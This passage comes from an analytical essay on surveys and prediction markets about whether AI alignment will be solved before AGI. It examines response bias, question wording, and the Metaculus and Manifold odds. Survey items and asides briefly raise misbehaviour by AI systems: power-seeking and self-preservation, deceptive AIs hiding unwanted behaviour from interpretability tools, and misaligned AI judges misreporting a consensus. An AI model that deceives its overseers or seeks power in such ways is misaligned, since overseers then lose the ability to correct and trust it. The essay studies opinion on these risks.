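Three of these four are complaints that the public overestimates how advanced AI is. A researcher could hold all three views and still accept Russell's argument, while leaving the work to a later generation.

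Researchers' answers about the value of alignment work did not track the expected date of HLMI, as they should have if timing were the main reason. From 2016 to 2022, the combined forecast's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060, while the share of researchers who thought the work at least as valuable as other work rose from a third to 60%. From 2022 to 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, but respondents still did not generally think the problem more valuable to work on than others. These are averages over different people, so timing could still matter to many individuals. But something else must have changed researchers' minds between 2016 and 2022, or the conferences had attracted authors with different views.

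The answer scale may explain part of the puzzle. To answer "more valuable", a researcher has to rank Russell's problem above the rest of AI, including her own work. "As valuable as other problems" is already a strong statement about a problem that few people work on. A separate question asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with current effort rather than with other problems, and the answers fit this reading. In 2022, 35% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research and 33% wanted much more, according to AI Impacts. The combined share was 49% in 2016 and 70% in 2023.

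The two questions concern different work, however. AI Impacts defined safety research as any AI-related research mainly aimed at reducing risks, and its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. Someone may want more of this research without being interested in Russell's problem.

### Where the doubts lie

Most researchers are sceptical of the public's worries about AI. In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", down from 59% in 2022. A similar share think that Russell describes a very important problem. AI Impacts gives most questions to random subsets of respondents, so the two majorities may not include many of the same people. But if each sample was representative, at least some researchers must hold both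 opinions.

They can do so because much of what they dismiss is not in Russell's passage. In 2016, six of the 74 descriptions were about people who expect AI to be human-like or sentient, an idea Russell rejects in his first line. Another five were about people who think AI will go outside its programming. Russell worries about almost the opposite, that a system will carry out its objective exactly as specified.

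The complaint that people expect conflict with AI is closer to Russell's argument, because he claims that capable systems will try to preserve themselves and gather resources. Researchers seem to doubt this claim more than the one about values. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was at least 50% for every trait except "take actions to attain power". Respondents disagreed about that trait, and Russell makes his claim only for sufficiently capable systems, which those of 2043 may not be. Still, the answers suggest that many of the 57% were thinking of the difficulty of specifying human values rather than of restraining a power-seeking machine.

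### From "harder" to "too late"

It is tempting to read the 57% as a majority who expect alignment to come too late. That inference fails, mainly because of how HLMI relates to the other problems in AI. HLMI has to do every task, so it arrives only when researchers have solved the last of the problems on the way. If they solve problem 1 at time T₁, problem 2 at time T₂ and so on up to problem m, then

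T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ).

Alignment is late if it is solved after the last of the other problems. "Harder than other problems" more naturally means harder than a typical one, which is a much weaker claim.

Alignment could be harder than most other AI problems and still be solved before HLMI. Suppose HLMI requires solving nine problems, which researchers will solve after 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 years, and that they will solve alignment after 18 years. Alignment is then harder than seven of the nine, and someone who knew all these dates could reasonably have answered "much harder", but researchers still solve it 12 years before HLMI. If a weaker form of AGI needs only the first seven problems, it arrives after 15 years, three years before alignment is solved.

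Respondents thought other AI problems differ this much in difficulty. In 2023 they thought most of the 39 tasks on AI Impacts' list were more likely than not to be feasible within ten years, but they estimated 22 years for routinely proving mathematical theorems that top journals would publish. A problem can be much harder than most tasks on the list and still be easier than the few expected to take longest.

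How soon a problem is solved also depends on how many people work on it. As a rough model, the time to a solution is the number of researcher-years the problem needs divided by the number of people working on it. A problem that needs 3,000 researcher-years and has 300 people working on it takes ten years, while one that needs only 1,000 but has 50 people takes twenty. Some of the 14% who in 2022 thought Russell's problem easier than other AI problems may therefore have expected it to remain unsolved because they thought nobody would work on it.

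The combination of answers is more worrying than the difficulty rating alone. If researchers think alignment is harder than other AI problems but act on the view that it is no more valuable to work on, it gets no extra effort, and the ratio of difficulty to effort (D / E) is large. The 70% who want more priority for safety research are some evidence in the other direction, if funders and companies listen to them.

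A respondent may also answer "much harder" because she thinks people will find the problem extremely hard, yet expect HLMI to solve it within a few months of arriving, only slightly after the deadline.

ESPAI has no question on whether Russell's problem will be solved by a given date. The closest questions in the 2023 wave are two about explanations, since being able to check why a system acts as it does would help people correct it. In the first, 61% of respondents said it was unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 20% said it was likely or very likely. In the second, the median answer was a 50% chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The survey's even-odds date for HLMI is four years later.

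Respondents were more confident about a less welcome trait, with about 82% thinking it likely or very likely that at least some systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. This could mean the Midas problem or merely ingenuity. A single badly designed system would be enough to make the prediction true, even if other systems were well aligned.

### Who answered

All of these percentages come from the 17% of researchers contacted by AI Impacts who replied in 2022 and the 15% who replied in 2023. Grace and colleagues argue that these response rates are normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations, like theirs. This is a fair defence of how they ran the survey, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

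How much bias would it take to overturn the main result? Let o be the observed share who say "harder" or "much harder", and suppose that people with this opinion are r times as likely to reply as everyone else. The true share p is then

p = o / (o + r × (1 − o)).

If 57% of respondents think alignment is harder than other AI problems, the true share falls below a majority once researchers who hold that view are about 1.33 times as likely to respond as those who don't. The true share is 47% if they are 1.5 times as likely to respond, and 40% if they are twice as likely. Even at 40%, about twice as many researchers in 2022 would think the problem harder than other problems as would think it easier. The claim that a majority of AI researchers think alignment harder is therefore fragile, but the claim that far more of them think it harder than easier holds in all these cases.

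Grace and colleagues used public data to compare 369 people who answered the 2023 survey with 589 who did not. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, the largest gap they found, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average. These gaps are large enough to overturn the majority if industry or senior researchers think differently about Russell's problem. Grace and colleagues found that most demographic factors had no statistically significant link with expectations about when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out, but someone's view of when it will arrive may be a poor guide to how hard they think it is to specify human values.

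It is harder to rule out that people interested in the subject were more likely to reply, which would make the sample lean towards worry. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were about twice as likely as those who had thought little about them to give an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. The vague invitation was meant to prevent this bias, but the emails also linked to earlier ESPAI surveys and named some of the researchers and their institutions. Anyone who followed the links could learn what kind of questions to expect. Another 492 people, 15% of all who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything.

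On average, 96% of people who saw a question in the 2023 survey answered it. But only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, so its answers are more likely to overrepresent people with strong opinions.

The 2023 wave also drew on six venues instead of two. To check whether this changed the results, Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at the original two conferences with those who had not. The two groups' dates for HLMI were about three months apart, and their dates for most individual tasks differed by less than a year. The published comparison covers only these dates, so it is indirect evidence about respondents' views on Russell's problem.

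AI Impacts says in its FAQ that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. It also concedes that its description of the 2022 survey was terse.

### Whether the passage leads the answers

The wording would be a problem even with a perfect sample. Respondents read a persuasive argument, attributed to Russell and illustrated with three well-known stories, and then say whether it points at an important problem, without seeing a reply to it. Politeness might push some of them towards yes, and "moderately important" is an easy answer for someone with no opinion. The order of the questions may add to this. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, respondents that year considered the chance that HLMI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example, before they reached Russell's passage.

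Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on the wording. AI researchers may be less affected because they are more used to the subject and to numbers, but their estimates for HLMI also depend on the framing.

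Researchers read the same passage in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but the share who thought the alignment problem at least as valuable to work on as other AI problems rose from a third to 60%. A leading passage can raise the numbers in every survey, but it cannot by itself explain the increase. The trend since 2016 is therefore more trustworthy than the level in any one year.

AI Impacts did test the wording of the separate question on how much to prioritize safety research. In 2023 it showed half of the respondents an extra example of such research, on finding and reducing bias in AI models, and the two halves gave almost the same answers (p = 0.56). One more example therefore makes little difference to a question that already has four, but this is weak evidence about the effect of a passage that argues for a conclusion. AI Impacts could test that effect in the same way, by showing a random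 half of respondents a short rebuttal of Russell alongside his argument. The gap between the two halves would measure how much the answers depend on his argument going unopposed.

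## Whether alignment researchers think their field is on track

In early 2024 AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment research group, asked people who work on alignment whether the field will solve it in time, a question ESPAI leaves out. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that current alignment research is "on track to solve alignment before we get to AGI" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The most common answer was "somewhat disagree".

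On its website, AE Studio puts the share of alignment researchers who expect today's methods to be enough to solve alignment before AGI at under 10%. An open letter from AE Studio links this figure to the 2024 survey. The website's wording differs slightly from the survey statement, which was about whether alignment research is on track. A researcher could agree with that statement but reject the claim about today's methods if she thought they would fail on superhuman systems but the field was developing better ones fast enough. The figure also doesn't mean that nine in ten disagreed, because some people will have chosen the neutral middle answer.

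### The survey and its respondents

Cameron Berg of AE Studio launched the questionnaire on 3 February 2024 in a post titled *Survey for alignment researchers*. The questionnaire took 10 to 15 minutes, and AE Studio donated $40 per eligible respondent to a safety organisation of their choice. About 125 people answered, almost all of them through posts on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, and the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

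The donations give a rough check on how many respondents were working researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) puts the total at $3,720, or 93 people at $40 each. Only respondents with a current grant for alignment work were eligible. AE Studio stopped donating on 9 March but left the form open, so a few later respondents may also have qualified. The company also estimates that about 80% of the sample, or about 99 people, had some kind of funding.

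*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an earlier essay, cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers in the world. If that was still about right in 2024, and most of the survey's 93 respondents were full-time technical safety researchers, the survey reached roughly 30% of the field. That would be a higher rate than ESPAI's, though both numbers are uncertain.

The open letter's description of the respondents as "top alignment researchers" is generous. Most were under 30, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. Their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, but also short training programmes. About 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, though some of these organisations may be very small.

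The incentive may have attracted people connected to AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try safety research. The programme was short of money at the time, and 37 of the 93 donations went to it. One respondent heard of the survey in the programme's online chat, wanted the programme to get the $40, and wasn't sure that he counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 participants had reported any involvement with AI Safety Camp, and that the programme had appealed publicly for funds, which may be why so many people chose it.

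AE Studio says that stricter criteria for who counts as a researcher do not change the main results. It published the anonymised answers and the code for its analysis tool in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, so that others can apply their own criteria. One respondent did this for the question on pausing AI and found that about 55% of people who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of the rest.

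Only a very skewed sample could overturn the result on the main question. If 10% of respondents agreed that the field was on track, everyone else would have to be nine times as likely to respond as people who agreed for the true share to be 50%. ESPAI's majority on the difficulty of alignment would disappear if people in that majority were just 1.33 times or so as likely to respond as everyone else.

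### What else the researchers thought

Respondents also thought current research covers the range of plausible approaches poorly. They were most excited about evaluations, which test how models behave, and interpretability, which studies how models work internally. Methods for removing deception or making a model's goals more robust came next, followed by plans to have AI systems solve alignment. Theoretical work, such as designing provably safe systems, came last.

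Berg and colleagues conclude that the field needs more neglected approaches, and they suspect that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because these bring quick, measurable and prestigious results. They acknowledge that AE Studio itself pursues neglected approaches. Someone pessimistic about the field could instead want ten times as many people on interpretability, or more time. More than 60% of respondents agreed with a statement in favour of "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Many respondents asked for new approaches in their written comments, so the conclusion has some support beyond the company's own interest.

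Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years (before early 2029), so short timelines cannot explain most of the pessimism. Researchers who held this view and also doubted that the field was on track were implying that more than five years of research along current lines would probably not be enough.

Two further statements were about work that makes AI more capable:

- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
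- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

Respondents generally disagreed with both. Berg and colleagues suggest that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work adds little. For the first statement, the wording is a simpler explanation. Almost any useful AI research has "some probability" of making AI more capable, so anyone who agreed would have to want most of the field, possibly including their own project, to stop.

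### Hopeful but not on track

The same people were significantly more optimistic about "having made significant alignment progress before AGI is developed" than they expected their colleagues to be. Berg and colleagues present this as good news, which seems odd given the pessimism about whether the field is on track.

The two statements require different amounts of progress. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance that the field will have finished all the necessary work when AGI arrives, a 60% chance that it will have finished at least half but not all, and a 35% chance that it will have finished less than half. If half the work counts as significant progress, she puts the chance of significant progress at 65% and the chance of a solution at 5%, so she should agree with one statement and disagree with the other.

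The finding about optimism also compares two averages. If respondents guessed that others would average 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the actual average was 3.1, they would be more optimistic than expected but still close to neutral. Berg and colleagues partly concede this when they add that researchers are at least "explicitly not pessimistic".

*Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* combines the two attitudes, saying "We're not on track" and, within a few lines, "I'm optimistic". Its author thinks aligning superhuman systems is a solvable machine-learning problem that needs a much bigger effort. His optimism is about what the field could achieve if it changed, whereas the survey's statement was about current research.

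The difference between significant progress on alignment and a solution matters less if the progress can be used to reach the solution. Jan Leike's plan would do this by aligning an AI that is good enough at alignment research and having it do the rest. In *Alignment is not solved*, he considers the objection that models may lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. He answers that they can try many ideas, filter the results and repeatedly replicate the most interesting ones. A researcher who found this convincing would need much less progress before AGI to call the field on track. Respondents in 2024 were only moderately excited about such plans, which fits their answers on whether the field was on track. If models have since become useful researchers, some respondents may have changed their minds.

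### What researchers think other researchers think

AE Studio's survey worded its statements about the field in two ways. The first began "I think", and the second, later in the questionnaire, began "I think the alignment community as a whole believes". Comparing the answers shows how well respondents know what others in their field believe.

| Subject | What respondents thought | What they expected others to think |
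|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Others generally expect it |
| Alignment and capabilities work | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Significant progress before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not particularly hopeful |
| Making the field more multidisciplinary | Over 55% in favour | Lukewarm |
| Promise of the main research directions | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | Nearly the same order |

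Berg and colleagues describe the mistakes as similar to the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their opinion. The first three rows look more like the opposite mistake, pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly assume that most of the others hold another.

One possible cause is that some opinions reach more people than others. Let s be the share of researchers who are pessimistic, and suppose colleagues hear a pessimist's opinion k times as often as an optimist's. The share of pessimists among the opinions that people hear is then

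k × s / (k × s + 1 − s).

If 40% of researchers are pessimists and colleagues hear them three times as often as everyone else, two thirds of the opinions people hear are pessimistic, and even careful listeners could get the majority wrong. This would happen in a field that is small, insular and too dependent on a few leading thinkers, which is how some respondents described theirs. It would also explain why people guessed the ranking of research directions so well, since they can see which projects their colleagues choose and which papers they publish, but not how hopeful they feel.

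The survey can't rule out a second explanation, that the guesses were right about the field and the sample was unrepresentative. Respondents guessed the views of the whole community, but AE Studio compared these guesses with the answers of the 125 or so people who filled in the form. The guesses could differ from the answers if experienced researchers expect AGI sooner and were less likely to reply. The accurate guesses about research directions are evidence against the sample being very unrepresentative, but it could still be unrepresentative on AGI dates.

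These errors make informal reports of a consensus unreliable. A journalist who asks ten alignment researchers what the field thinks gets ten guesses about their colleagues' views. If all ten have read the same few essays, their agreement is only weak evidence of what those colleagues think. The organiser of a 2021 survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, had guessed in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations saw more than a 10% chance that the field would fail to solve some technical problem and that harm would follow. That guess might be right, but testing it requires a survey.

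Mistaken beliefs about what others think can also affect what people do. A researcher who wrongly thinks her colleagues disapprove of anything that might advance capabilities may drop a useful project. AE Studio's parallel survey of about 250 members of the effective altruism movement suggests that funding can follow perceived opinion too. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents' own ratings of AI and other existential risks as a cause averaged 3.84, but they expected the community's average to be 4.43. The most-funded causes matched the predicted ranking better than the actual one. AE Studio thinks the movement's main funders hold the stronger view and members mistake it for everyone's.

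Interviewers can try to keep second-order beliefs out of the answers. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer spoke with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to rely on their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. That instruction helps only if the experts can tell which of their opinions came from other people.

### The EA Forum polls of 2026

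Two years later, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which studies how to make AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, also struggled to work out what the field believed. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) reports that CaML's staff kept meeting people with "very different intuitions" about the balance of opinion. So in June they posted seven statements on the EA Forum for anyone to vote on, and a second round in July had fifteen.

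None of the 22 statements was about whether alignment will be ready before AGI. The closest, in the second round, was that s-risk research in AI is on track and making good progress. S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and they are a small part of what alignment researchers work on. Of the 73 people who voted, 3 (4%) agreed with the statement, and the average rating was −2.0 on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

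A panel of alignment researchers voted privately on fourteen of the statements before the public did. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* lists 14 panellists, though some versions of the announcement mention 15. The panel included the blogger Scott Alexander, the philosopher Jeff Sebo and Cameron Berg, who had helped to run the AE Studio survey. The panel also disagreed that s-risk research was on track.

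This result resembles the one from 2024 but is not a replication, because the topic is narrower and the public voters did not have to work in alignment. One voter said that clear feedback is lacking, so progress is hard to judge. Another said that the answer depends on how one defines good progress. Both complaints apply equally to alignment as a whole, and respondents to the AE Studio survey had also worried about the lack of objective measures of research impact.

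In the public vote, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, which were among the methods researchers favoured in 2024. The panel was split, with an average of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6. With 14 people, the standard error is about 0.7 (2.6 / √14), so the average is indistinguishable from zero. One panellist thought the tools would fail only if developers trained strongly against them or let an AI help train its successor.

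Howie Lempel, a commenter, objected that the panel was not representative. By his count, about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more focused on suffering. He wrote that nobody would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on these topics. CaML accepted the criticism. The panel differed from the public on whether extra s-risk work is worth more than extra work on existential risk, with an average vote of +1.2 against the public's −1.2.

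Vasco Grilo, another reader, declined to vote, saying the statements were so vague that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He advised CaML to write statements precise enough for Metaculus, and gave little weight to forecasts made in a few minutes. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) had asked for less than five minutes of readers' time for all fifteen statements. The AE Studio statement is also vague, because it defines neither "solve" nor "AGI". It is still good evidence about researchers' mood, since someone who thought alignment was nearly solved would be unlikely to choose "somewhat disagree" under any ordinary definition.

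In February 2026, a separate poll, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, covered leaders' views on existential risk and when AGI will arrive.

### Who becomes an alignment researcher

People's reasons for choosing to work on alignment are closely related to whether they think the field is on track. One could ask three people who might join the field how likely alignment is to be solved in time with the present effort, and how likely with twice as much.

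| Person | Present effort | Twice the effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| Fatalist | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| Worried but hopeful | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

People who think the field is not on track but that significant progress is possible have the strongest reason to join it. AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers found this combination of views. A field made up of such people would give these answers whether alignment was easy, hard or impossible, so the survey is weaker evidence about the difficulty of alignment than the respondents' expertise might suggest.

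Temperament may have a similar effect. Respondents scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, which includes sensitivity to negative emotion, while the leaders of alignment organisations were unusually optimistic. Berg and colleagues could also predict respondents' positions on alignment from personality and moral questionnaires better than chance. The best predictor of support for a pause was how much a person valued individual liberty. Some of the answers therefore depend on who joined the field as well as on what they learned there. This doesn't show that the researchers are wrong, since worried people may have noticed a real danger sooner.

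Funding also makes these answers harder to interpret. Most respondents had funding for alignment work, and a field that was nearly finished would need less of it, which gives them a reason to say the work is not on track. Leaders who are raising money also have a reason to sound hopeful, because they have to persuade donors that the work can succeed. The answer "not on track, but hopeful" is consistent with both pressures.

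Surveys can also miss growing optimism because researchers who become convinced that the field is on track may leave it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit safety work in 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough, which removed one likely "agree" from any later survey. Suppose 20 of a field's 200 researchers think it is on track. Good results convince another 40, and 45 of those 60 then leave for other work. Of the 155 who remain, 15 think the field is on track. A survey would find about 10% agreement both before and after, although the share among the original 200 had risen to 30%. According to Transformer, fewer people now expect that alignment has to succeed on the first attempt. Finding out whether alignment researchers have become more confident since 2024 would require surveying the same respondents again, including those who have left the field.

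## Forecasting-site odds that alignment comes before AGI

Alignment researchers surveyed by AE Studio in 2024 said their field was not on track, but they were not asked for a probability. On Metaculus, 212 people have forecast a closely related question: "Will the control problem be solved before the creation of 'weak' Artificial General Intelligence?" The community prediction is 1%. Similar-sounding questions on Metaculus and Manifold have produced forecasts of 5%, 11% and 35%. Differences in the deadline and in what counts as a solution could explain most of the spread, though the 35% also rests on very few traders.

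### The control problem and weak AGI

The question covers the control problem, which is broader than alignment. According to *AI safety and timelines*, an entry in Metaculus' essay contest from April 2022, the control problem also includes other ways of keeping an AI in check, such as restricting what it can do. Because a complete solution to alignment would also count, anyone who agrees with the 1% forecast should think researchers have at most a 1% chance of solving alignment by the deadline.

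The deadline is the arrival of weak AGI, which has its own Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). An older copy of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lacks the word "weakly", so early forecasts about "the first AGI" often refer to the same test. To pass, a single software system has to meet four criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. For example, it has to pass for human in a typed conversation and match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.

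The weak-AGI criteria are a low bar for a deadline meant to mark when AI becomes dangerous. Critics of the question point out that none of its tasks is dangerous, so a system that can do them need not be dangerous either. Training a system for these particular tasks would also be much easier than building a general one. If weak AGI turns out to be harmless, researchers could miss the deadline and still solve the control problem before anyone builds a dangerous system.

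But some of the test's criteria could also delay the date when an AI passes it. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which the test doesn't allow. Another criterion involves Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game that companies have little reason to make their best models play. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader cited the game and the requirement for a unified system as reasons to bet no. An AI could be doing advanced research before any system meets the Metaculus definition, and researchers would then have longer to solve the control problem than the word "weak" suggests.

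The question resolves as no if the solution arrives after weak AGI, even if it comes before superintelligence. In April 2022 this rule hardly mattered, because forecasters gave a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within six months. By late October 2025, the median gap shown on the page for Anthony's question was 32.8 months. A solution two years after weak AGI could now come early enough to prevent a disaster and still count as a no.

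In April 2022 the community prediction was 10%. By October 2024, according to Metaculus, it had fallen to 1%. Much of the fall follows from the deadline moving closer. The median forecast for weak AGI was 2037 in April 2022, about 15 years away, and April 2028 in October 2024, three and a half years away. Suppose the chance of a solution is the same every year. A 10% chance over 15 years then becomes, over 3.5 years,

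1 − 0.9^(3.5/15) ≈ 2.4%.

So a forecaster who had learned nothing about alignment research since 2022 would still have cut her forecast by about three quarters. The remaining fall, from 2.4% to 1%, may have happened because forecasters became more pessimistic about the research, or only because different people were forecasting.

The mean forecast is 4.5%, so some people must be much more hopeful than the median forecaster. If everyone counts equally, the 212 forecasts add up to 954 percentage points. The lower half are at 1% or less and contribute at most 106 points, so the upper half must average at least 8%. But ten people at 75% and everyone else at 1% would produce the same mean, and those ten might have a looser idea of "solved". Some of the high forecasts may also date from 2022, when 10% was normal, and come from people who never returned to the question. The median favours recent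 forecasts, so these older ones affect it less.

### Later deadlines and easier tests

Metaculus also has a series of questions about the world five years after AGI. One of them, *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024), had a community prediction of 11% from 44 forecasters in November 2025. Philosophical competence roughly means the ability to reason well about questions such as what is morally valuable. An AI could follow its users' instructions perfectly but reason badly about ethics, or reason well but pursue a goal its developers never intended, so the 11% is not a forecast about alignment in the usual sense. It is closer to a forecast about Carlsmith's complete alignment, which concerns an AI's values rather than its obedience.

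The 35% is the price of the Manifold market *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, announced it in March 2025 in *AI markets on Manifold* (2025), along with two markets on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or switch it off. One is on whether the company that builds the first AGI will make corrigibility a priority, and the other is on whether doing so will produce safe results.

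McCluskey sets the conditions for a yes in his prompt for the three AI systems that will help him judge. At least 90% of leading AI developers must have agreed on a clear plan for the safety of any further development. The plan counts as safe if at least two thirds of well-informed people agree that its benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and that delaying AI for more safety research would do little to reduce the chance of catastrophe. To count as clear, it must be as specific as the Manhattan Project was a year before Hiroshima, or the Apollo programme two years before the moon landing. Vague assurances like those AI companies gave in 2024 would not qualify.

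This is a demanding standard of agreement, but a plan is still easier to produce than a solution. NASA had a clear plan in 1967 but had not yet landed anyone on the moon. A plan might also be to develop AI slowly under close supervision while alignment remains unsolved.

| Question | What has to happen | Deadline | Odds | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, control problem | A solution to the control problem | Weak AGI | 1% | 212 |
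| will_aldred, philosophical competence | AI that reasons well about philosophy | Five years after AGI | 11% | 44 |
| *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* | Agreement on a clear, safe plan | One year after general AI, void if none by 2050 | 35% | 10 |

One person could hold all three of these views. In October 2025 the median forecasts on Metaculus were October 2027 for weak AGI and June 2033 for the stronger version, general AI. On those dates, McCluskey's deadline would fall in June 2034, almost seven years after the deadline for the control problem.

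The extra time explains only part of the gap. A 1% chance over the two years to October 2027 is about 0.5% a year, and at that rate the chance would reach only about 4% by June 2034. To get to 35%, the yearly chance has to rise to about 6% after weak AGI arrives. A forecaster might expect such a rise because AI systems would then do much of the research, because a plan is easier than a solution, or because companies would take safety more seriously. Metaculus forecasters do seem to expect companies to take safety more seriously. On the page of will_aldred's question, they put the chance that some leading AI company would have no internal safety team at 67% for 2026 and 24% for 2036.

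The three figures are therefore compatible, but they don't support one another. Someone who thinks a plan has a 5% chance could also accept the 1% and the 11%.

Manifold users have also bet on what the reason would be if things go well. In the market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, one option is that humanity delays AI for long enough, and works hard enough, that "alignment gets solved first". Traders put the probability of this explanation at 5%, given an okay outcome. A trader who accepts that figure and thinks an okay outcome is 50% likely gives only a 2.5% chance to an okay outcome reached in this way. The option leaves out the possibility that alignment is easy enough to solve without a long delay.

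The Manifold market's strict definition of "okay" requires that existing humans not die or suffer any other awful fate, and that the outcome achieve at least 20% of the value of the best possible future. A reader of *Manifold if okay AGI why*, a post announcing the market, asked why 20% should be okay and 0.00002% not, since even a tiny share of the universe's resources is very large compared with anything people can imagine. If an AI kept the galaxy's resources and left humans only enough to live comfortably, the outcome would not count as okay, so the forecast would exclude it.

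### What distorts the odds

McCluskey's market had ten traders and a volume of only about 1,000 units of Manifold's play currency. New users get 1,000 units for signing up, so one newcomer could bet about as much as all earlier traders combined. McCluskey asked his readers to trade more and promised to create more AI markets if they did. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 had 268 traders and about forty times the volume. Having few participants distorts a Metaculus median less than it distorts a market price.

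People also have little reason to correct a price if they have to wait years for their winnings. Suppose a trader thinks the true chance in McCluskey's market is 50%. At a price of 35 units for a contract that pays 100, she expects a profit of 43%. If the market settles in nine years, that is about 4% a year, and she could probably earn more in markets that settle sooner. She could sell earlier if others came to agree with her, but in a market with ten traders there may be nobody to buy.

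The problem is worse for unlikely events, whose prices can stay too high for years because betting against them earns little. If an option costs 5% and its true chance is 1%, someone who bets against it pays 95 units for an expected 99, a gain of about 4% over the whole wait, however long it is. In the okay-outcome market, solving alignment first had a price of 5%. A joke option about people who split their arguments into many categories to make them look stronger had a price of 3%, as did a serious option about an unaligned AI that happens to want a good universe.

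One option in Manifold's market *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* is that a company will solve the core problems of alignment. The market has already resolved as N/A, which gives traders their stakes back, and is due to resolve again in 2060. Traders therefore don't have their stakes tied up until then, but they also lose most of the reward for being right.

The person who settles the market can matter as much as the traders. McCluskey will choose the three AI systems by his impression of their fairness and their access to recent news. His instructions are to interpret the prompt as people would have understood it in March 2025. He will also check the systems' summaries of expert opinion against what human experts are saying, and he has promised not to trade. Even with these sensible precautions, a trader has to guess how AI systems that don't yet exist will interpret a prompt about,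 among other things, what leading AI systems believe. Badly misaligned systems might have a reason to report that everyone agreed on a safe plan.

McCluskey also wants forecasts of catastrophe on prediction markets to fall before he resolves his own market as yes. This adds a check from people with something at stake, but those markets have the same distortions as his.

McCluskey has less control over the timing, because that depends on Metaculus's stronger AGI question. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put a 76% chance on that question resolving before there is anything the Manifold market's creator would feel comfortable calling AGI. The creator worries that a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself might satisfy the Metaculus question. If such a model does, McCluskey's market could settle before AI systems have contributed much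 to alignment research, so a trader who was hoping for their help should pay less for a yes. The 76% is weak evidence, since it comes from only seven traders predicting one person's judgment.

The last distortion is specific to forecasts about catastrophe. A trader gets nothing if everyone is dead when the market should settle, so she may ignore those outcomes altogether. Let p be the probability that researchers solve alignment in time, s the probability of surviving until settlement if they do, and u the probability of surviving until then if they don't. A trader who counts only worlds with a payout should be willing to pay

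q = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × u].

If traders see a 30% chance that alignment is solved first (p = 0.3), certain survival after a solution (s = 1) and a 60% chance of survival without one (u = 0.6), the price should be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.42), or about 42%. The price would be higher than any trader's own estimate. A Metaculus forecaster who cares only about her score has the same incentive to forecast above her own estimate.

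Anyone who knows u can reverse the calculation. If every trader in McCluskey's market reasoned this way and thought u was 0.6, a price of 35% would mean they believed the chance was 24%. If they thought u was 0.9, it would mean they believed the chance was about 33%.

Only deaths before settlement matter, though, which limits the effect on these questions. The control-problem question should settle when weak AGI arrives, and few people expect a disaster before then. Even at u = 0.6, a forecast of 1% would correspond to a belief of 0.6%. McCluskey's market settles a year after general AI, so a catastrophe that takes longer to develop would not affect it.

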